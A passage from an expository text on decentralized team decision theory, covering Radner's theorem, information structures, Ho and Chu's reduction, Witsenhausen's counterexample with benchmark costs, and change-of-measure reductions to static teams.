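Radner's theorem also applies to some games in which the players have different payoffs. If a game has a potential function in each state, its Nash equilibria are the person-by-person optimal profiles of an imaginary team whose payoff is the potential. If the potential is strictly concave and the theorem's other conditions hold, the game has at most one equilibrium. Ui develops this approach, which Başar and Ho had used for two-player quadratic games in 1974.

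The earlier market with four firms becomes an example if we replace the 10 in the price formula with an uncertain level of demand and give each firm its own noisy estimate of that level. The potential is still strictly concave in every state, so there is only one equilibrium. If demand and the estimates are jointly normal, and we ignore the constraint that output cannot be negative, each firm's equilibrium output is linear in its estimate.

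The equilibrium maximises the potential, which is not the firms' total profit. A result about what is best for a team therefore describes what the firms will do, whether or not it is good for them. More precise information can even leave the firms worse off, which cannot happen in a team.

### Infinitely many agents

The theorem needs a finite number of agents. Suppose that each of N agents sees θ plus its own independent noise, and that the cost is

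(ū − θ)² + the average of the uᵢ²,

where ū is the average action. For every finite N, the best rule is uᵢ = yᵢ/(3 + 1/N). With infinitely many agents, the team's cost is the limit of this expression, and a change by one agent has no effect on it. Every profile with a finite cost is then person-by-person optimal, including the one in which everyone always chooses 0, which costs 1. The rule uᵢ = yᵢ/3 costs only ⅔.

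Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, avoid the problem by solving the finite teams first. If the best policies converge in a suitably uniform way as N grows, and the costs do not become too large, the limiting policies are optimal for the infinite team. In the example, the limit of yᵢ/(3 + 1/N) is yᵢ/3. They also show that, under convexity and symmetry, the agents can all use the same policy without loss of optimality. Infinite teams also arise from control problems that never end, since each period contributes at least one agent when such a problem can be reduced to a static team.

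## Teams in which actions change what others know

The proof of Radner's theorem compares two policy profiles by gradually changing one into the other, which works because no agent's observations change along the way. In a dynamic team, a change in agent 1's policy can change what agent 2 sees, and therefore what agent 2 does. Some dynamic teams can still be converted into static ones, depending on how much the affected agents know about the agents who affect them.

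### Three classes of information structure

Control theorists sort teams with a fixed order into three classes. The examples use the earlier lamp problem, in which agent 1 sees a lamp and may flip its switch, a passer-by may flip it too, and agent 2 then has a turn.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Every agent knows everything that earlier agents knew. | Agent 2 sees the lamp now and also knows whether it was on at the start. |
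| Partially nested | Every agent knows whatever was known to the agents whose actions affect its information. | Agents 1 and 2 each look after a different lamp. Agent 3 sees agent 1's lamp before and after agent 1's turn, but never sees agent 2's lamp. |
| Nonclassical | Some agent's information depends on the action of another agent, but the first does not know what the other knew. | Agent 2 sees only whether the lamp is on now. |

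Every classical structure is partially nested, and so is every static one, because no action in a static team affects anyone's information. A classical team knows as much at each step as a single decision maker with a perfect memory, so dynamic programming can solve its problem. Mrani-Zentar and colleagues extend the classes to nonsequential teams by requiring each class's condition to hold in every order of actions that can occur.

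### Subtracting another agent's influence

In the classical version of the lamp problem, agent 2 can work out whether agent 1 flipped the switch if it knows agent 1's policy. Ho and Chu used the same inference in 1972 to turn partially nested teams into static ones.

Take the team from the previous section, in which θ, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard normal variables and the cost is (u₁ + u₂ − θ)² + u₁² + u₂². Agent 1 sees y₁ = θ + ε₁. Agent 2 now sees y₁ too, together with a reading that agent 1's action shifts:

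z = θ + ε₂ + u₁.

Since agent 2 knows y₁ and agent 1's policy, it can calculate u₁ = γ₁(y₁) and subtract it. This leaves

y₂ = z − γ₁(y₁) = θ + ε₂,

which no action affects. Agent 2 can also recover z from y₂ by adding γ₁(y₁) back. Once γ₁ is fixed, any rule that uses y₁ and z therefore has a counterpart that uses y₁ and y₂ and prescribes the same action in every state. The lowest possible cost is the same as in the static team where agent 2 sees y₁ and y₂.

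Radner's theorem applies to that static team, and its unique best profile is

u₁ = y₁/6 and u₂ = y₁/12 + y₂/6.

Substituting y₂ = z − y₁/6 gives agent 2's rule for the original team, u₂ = y₁/18 + z/6. The average cost is 7/12, or about 0.58. In the previous section, the cost was 0.60 when each agent saw only its own observation and 0.56 when both agents saw both observations.

Ho and Chu proved that the conversion works for every partially nested team with linear observations, jointly normal variables and a strictly convex quadratic cost, so the best rules in such a team are linear apart from a constant. Later work extended it to other partially nested teams in which an agent can undo the effect of earlier actions once it knows them. But Mahajan and colleagues noted in 2012 that little was known about solving partially nested teams outside this linear, quadratic and normal case.

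The conversion preserves the best profiles, but not every property that depends on comparing one agent's alternatives. In the static team, agent 1 can change its policy without changing agent 2's action, whereas in the original team the same change shifts z, and agent 2 may react.

The earlier team that earns 2 at (1,1), 1 at (0,0) and nothing otherwise shows the difference without any uncertainty. Suppose only agent 2 sees the other's action. Agent 1's policy determines u₁, so the conversion produces a team in which neither agent sees anything. The highest payoff is 2 in both versions, and in the static version (0,0) is person-by-person optimal. In the original, two profiles lead to (0,0), one in which agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 always chooses 0, and one in which agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 copies. Only the first is person-by-person optimal, because if agent 2 copies, agent 1 gains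 by switching to 1.

Sanjari, Başar and Yüksel found that when players have different goals, the equilibria can change. In Başar's game, for instance, player 1 can make threats only if it sees x₁.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Before Witsenhausen's 1968 paper, one might have expected linear rules to be best in any team with linear equations, a quadratic cost and normal variables. He disproved this with two agents and two equations:

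x₁ = x₀ + u₁ and x₂ = x₁ − u₂.

The initial state x₀ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Agent 1 sees x₀ exactly. Agent 2 sees y = x₁ + v, where v is standard normal noise, independent of x₀. The team minimises the average of

k²u₁² + x₂².

Agent 1 knows the state, but moving it adds to the cost, while agent 2 can move it at no cost but observes it only through noise. The structure is nonclassical because u₁ affects y and agent 2 does not know x₀, so agent 2 cannot subtract agent 1's influence. If agent 2 also saw x₀, agent 1 could do nothing, agent 2 could choose u₂ = x₀, and the cost would be zero.

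The policies always determine one outcome, since u₁ = γ₁(x₀) and then u₂ = γ₂(x₀ + u₁ + v). The only difficulty is finding the best policies.

The standard benchmark uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5. In the table, agent 2 uses the best linear rule when agent 1's rule is linear. When agent 1 moves the state to one of a few fixed values, agent 2 assumes that x₁ is the value nearest to what it sees.

| What agent 1 does | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's error | Total |
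|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the state alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| cancels the state completely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| removes 4.2% of the state | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| removes 95.8% of the state | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| moves the state to 5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 0.404 | 0.000 | 0.404 |
| moves it to 4 or −4, whichever is nearer | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| moves it to the nearest of −10.5, −3.5, 3.5 and 10.5 | 0.168 | 0.021 | 0.189 |

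Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, show that the best linear cost at the benchmark is exactly 1 − k² = 0.96. Two linear profiles reach it, improving on leaving the state alone by only 0.16%. Witsenhausen's nonlinear policy, which moves the state to 5 or −5, has a cost of 0.4043, according to a recalculation by Lu and Li (2026) in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*.

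The nonlinear policies work because agent 1 uses its action to send a message as well as to move the state. Control theorists call this use of an action signaling. If x₁ can only be 4 or −4, agent 2 almost always identifies it from the sign of y, and then cancels it. With four possible values, agent 1 moves the state a shorter distance on average, and neighbouring values still differ by seven standard deviations of the noise.

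### Why the proof for static teams fails

For fixed x₀ and v, the cost is convex in the actions u₁ and u₂ but not in the policies, because changing γ₁ also changes the input to agent 2's policy γ₂.

The cost is not convex in the policies, as the two best linear profiles show. In one, x₁ is 0.958 times x₀ and u₂ is 0.958 times y. In the other, both multipliers are 0.042. The profile halfway between them, with both multipliers equal to ½, would have a cost of at most 0.96 if the cost were convex, but its cost is 2.06. Even if agent 2 replies as well as possible to agent 1's halfway rule, the cost is 1.11.

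Both linear profiles are also person-by-person optimal, even when an agent may switch to a nonlinear rule. If agent 2 uses u₂ = κy, agent 1's expected cost for a given x₀ is

k²u₁² + (1 − κ)²x₁² + κ²,

which is quadratic in u₁, so its best reply is linear. If agent 1's rule is linear, x₁ and y are jointly normal, and agent 2's best estimate of x₁ is linear in y. In a static team with a convex, smooth cost, that would normally be enough to prove that the profile is optimal. Here each linear profile costs more than five times as much as the best policies found so far.

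### The search for the best policy

According to Zhu and Başar, choosing the best pair of values, close to 4 and −4, and letting agent 2 estimate x₁ as accurately as possible lowers the cost to 0.3648. Numerical searches over more general rules have found much lower costs. Lee, Lau and Ho reached 0.1673, as cited in *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020). Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) reached 0.16692462, the lowest cost known at the time, in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. Later searches have made small improvements. Tseng's *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* credits the best-known results to an earlier algorithm, which its solver generalises. The best known cost is about 0.167, and the policies that achieve it look like staircases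 with slightly sloping steps.

An optimal policy exists, but nobody has found it or calculated its exact cost. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) derives a lower bound on the cost for versions in which the state is a list of numbers. It uses this bound to show that strategies which round the state to a regular grid of points have costs within a constant factor of the optimum. Lu and Li cite a result of Mitter and Sahai that, for suitable sequences of k and σ, the ratio of the best linear cost to the cost of a rounding strategy grows without bound.

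Lu and Li also determined exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most ½, they are optimal for every k. For larger σ, let q be the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

Linear rules are then optimal if and only if k is at least (2 − q)√(1 − q²). This threshold is about 1.57 for σ = 1 and 1.98 for σ = 5, and it approaches 2 as σ grows. The benchmark's k of 0.2 is far below it.

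Part of their proof concerns rules for agent 1 that are close to x₁ = αx₀, for some number α, when the state x₀ is large. Agent 1 could instead move every state above some very large T to a single point slightly further out, and agent 2 could treat any observation near that point as coming from it. Other states hardly ever produce such observations, so the change adds almost nothing to the cost from those states. Below the threshold, the change lowers the total cost.

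It follows that the ratio x₁/x₀ under an optimal rule below the threshold does not approach a limit as x₀ grows. An optimal rule therefore cannot consist of finitely many straight pieces, which excludes every finite staircase. It also cannot be a single formula built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, which may explain why nobody has found such a formula. A finite staircase may still be nearly optimal, because very large states are rare.

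Even the choice among linear rules becomes complicated with more than two stages. Zhu and Başar add a third agent, so that agent 2's actions also add to the cost, and agent 3 sees only a noisy version of the state after agent 2 acts. For k = 0.2 and σ = 5, they find three linear profiles that no small change improves. Agent 1 can do almost all the work, agents 1 and 2 can share it, or both can leave it to agent 3. Sharing gives a cost of 0.901, and the other two give 0.958 each. Which profile has the lowest cost depends on the variance of the initial state, which is 25 here. It is best for agent 1 to do the work if the variance is below about 21.9, and for agent 3 to do it above about 28.2. The best multipliers jump at both points.

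Versions with long sequences of states are easier to analyse, because an agent can spread its message over many of them. *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) characterises the achievable combinations of effort and estimation error when agent 1 sees the states one at a time. For some parameter values, the two-point policy beats the best linear rule in this setting too.

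### Moving the dependence into the cost

In 1988 Witsenhausen found a way to make a dynamic team static without requiring agents to know what earlier agents knew. The method replaces each agent's signal with random noise that no action affects, and changes the cost function to compensate.

Suppose a fair coin makes the state ω either 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees ω and chooses u₁, which is 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees a signal y, which equals u₁ with probability 0.9 and 1 − u₁ otherwise, and then guesses ω. The team loses 1 if the guess is wrong and 0.2 if u₁ = 1. The information structure is nonclassical because agent 1's choice affects agent 2's signal, but agent 2 does not know ω.

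In the static version, y is a fair coin flip independent of agent 1. To compensate, we multiply the cost by the ratio of y's original probability to its probability under the fair coin. This factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if y equals u₁ and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 otherwise. The table shows the calculation for the profile in which agent 1 copies the state and agent 2 copies its signal.

| ω | y | Cost | Probability in the original team | Factor | Cost in the static team |
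|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.36 |

In the original team, the average cost is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.20. In the static team, the four rows are equally likely, so the average is 0.80/4 = 0.20. The averages also agree for the other fifteen profiles, because the factor turns one set of probabilities into the other whatever the agents do. *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (2019) gives the general formula for finite teams, in which the new cost includes one such probability for each agent's signal.

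This conversion, unlike Ho and Chu's, does not use any agent's policy. It leaves each agent's set of policies and each profile's average cost unchanged. Anything that depends only on comparing these averages also stays the same, including which profiles are best and which are person-by-person optimal. The Nash equilibria of a game are likewise unchanged if we multiply every player's cost by the same factor.

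This also means the reduction cannot remove bad solutions. Suppose agent 1 always chooses 0 and agent 2 always guesses 0. The average cost is 0.5. Neither agent can lower it alone, because a signal from agent 1 would add to the cost and be ignored, and agent 2 has no useful signal to respond to. The profile is therefore person-by-person optimal in both versions.

The method needs one fixed distribution that can replace the signal's actual distribution whatever the earlier agents do. Any signal that is impossible under the fixed distribution must also be impossible in the original team (the absolute continuity condition). A suitable distribution always exists when there are finitely or countably many signals, but may not exist when there is a continuum of them. For example, if agent 2 sees agent 1's real-valued action exactly, no single distribution gives every possible action a positive probability.

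The noise in Witsenhausen's counterexample satisfies the condition. In its static version, y is standard normal and the cost is

(k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²)·exp(x₁y − x₁²/2), with x₁ = x₀ + u₁.

This cost is no longer convex in the actions. If x₀, y and u₂ are all 0, it equals 1.04u₁²·exp(−u₁²/2), which rises from 0 at u₁ = 0 to about 0.77 at u₁ = √2 and then falls back towards 0. Radner's theorem therefore does not apply, although the team is static. According to *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015), the reduction can also make a continuous cost discontinuous or a bounded cost unbounded if the factors are badly behaved.

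### What the static version is good for

Mahajan and colleagues concluded in 2012 that the reduction was not practically useful because little was known about solving static teams that are not linear, quadratic and normal. This is fair for calculating best policies, but the reduction has been useful in proofs. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, used it to show that a class of dynamic teams has optimal policies. Zhu and Başar did the same for their version of the counterexample with any number of stages.

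It can also produce equations for the best policies. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, derive two for the counterexample. Agent 2 should estimate x₁ as accurately as possible from y. Agent 1's rule should satisfy, for each x₀,

k²(x₀ − x₁) = E[x₁ − u₂] + ½·E[v·(x₁ − u₂)²].

The first term on the right is the effect of moving the state with agent 2's action held fixed. The second, which signaling adds, is the effect of changing what agent 2 sees.

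Telsang and colleagues solved the equations numerically and obtained a cost of 0.1712 at the benchmark, slightly worse than the record. The equations do not identify the best policy, because both linear profiles that cost 0.96 also satisfy them. Telsang and colleagues also prove a theorem on the existence and uniqueness of solutions, but its conditions cannot hold at the benchmark because the equations have at least two solutions there.

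### When the order is not fixed

Mrani-Zentar and colleagues extended Witsenhausen's reduction to nonsequential teams. Under property C, the state and the earlier actions determine who acts next and, apart from noise, what that agent sees. Given the state and those actions, the probability of each turn's signal does not depend on the policies, so the static version can have one factor per turn, as it does for a fixed order. The proof uses their imaginary agents and requires absolute continuity, which always holds for the countable sets of signals assumed in their theorem.

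We can try this on agents 1 and 2 from the earlier example, whose order depends on the state. Agent 1 sees ω·u₂ and agent 2 sees (1 − ω)·u₁. In the static version, each agent sees its own fair coin. The factor is 4 if both coins match the signals the state and actions would have produced, and 0 otherwise. Suppose agent 1 does the opposite of its coin and agent 2 copies its own. In state 0, only the coins (0,1) match, which gives the joint action (1,1). In state 1, only (0,0) matches, which gives (1,0). These are the outcomes of the original system. Each pair of coins has probability 1/4, which the factor of 4 cancels.

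Mrani-Zentar and colleagues report that, in finite systems with such a static version, existing learning algorithms are guaranteed to converge to an optimal profile, even if nobody has written out that version's cost function. Nonsequential teams especially need such methods, because without a fixed order it is hard to work backwards from the last decision.

Mrani-Zentar and colleagues conclude that under conditions weaker than C, such as solvability, any possible reduction depends on the policies or includes them in the new cost, and that this limits its use. Andersland's extra agent, which guesses everybody's actions in advance, leads to such a problem. If the cost changes with the policies, two profiles are no longer being compared within one static team, so results about static teams do not carry over.

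This conclusion is too pessimistic for finite systems. Witsenhausen's three-agent cycle is solvable, although nobody can act first. We can replace each agent's signal with a fair coin flip, and multiply the payoff by 8 if the three coins match the signals that the actions would produce, and by 0 otherwise. As in the earlier imitation of the cycle by discarding runs, exactly one of the eight combinations matches, so every profile keeps its original average payoff. The new payoff function does not depend on the policies, and the three agents can act in any order. The same construction works for every finite solvable structure, with the factor equal to the number of possible combinations of signals. It fails for the pair of agents who see each other's actions, because the number of matching combinations varies with their policies. For that pair, the static version adds the payoffs of both solutions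 if both agents copy, and assigns a payoff of zero to a profile that has no outcome.
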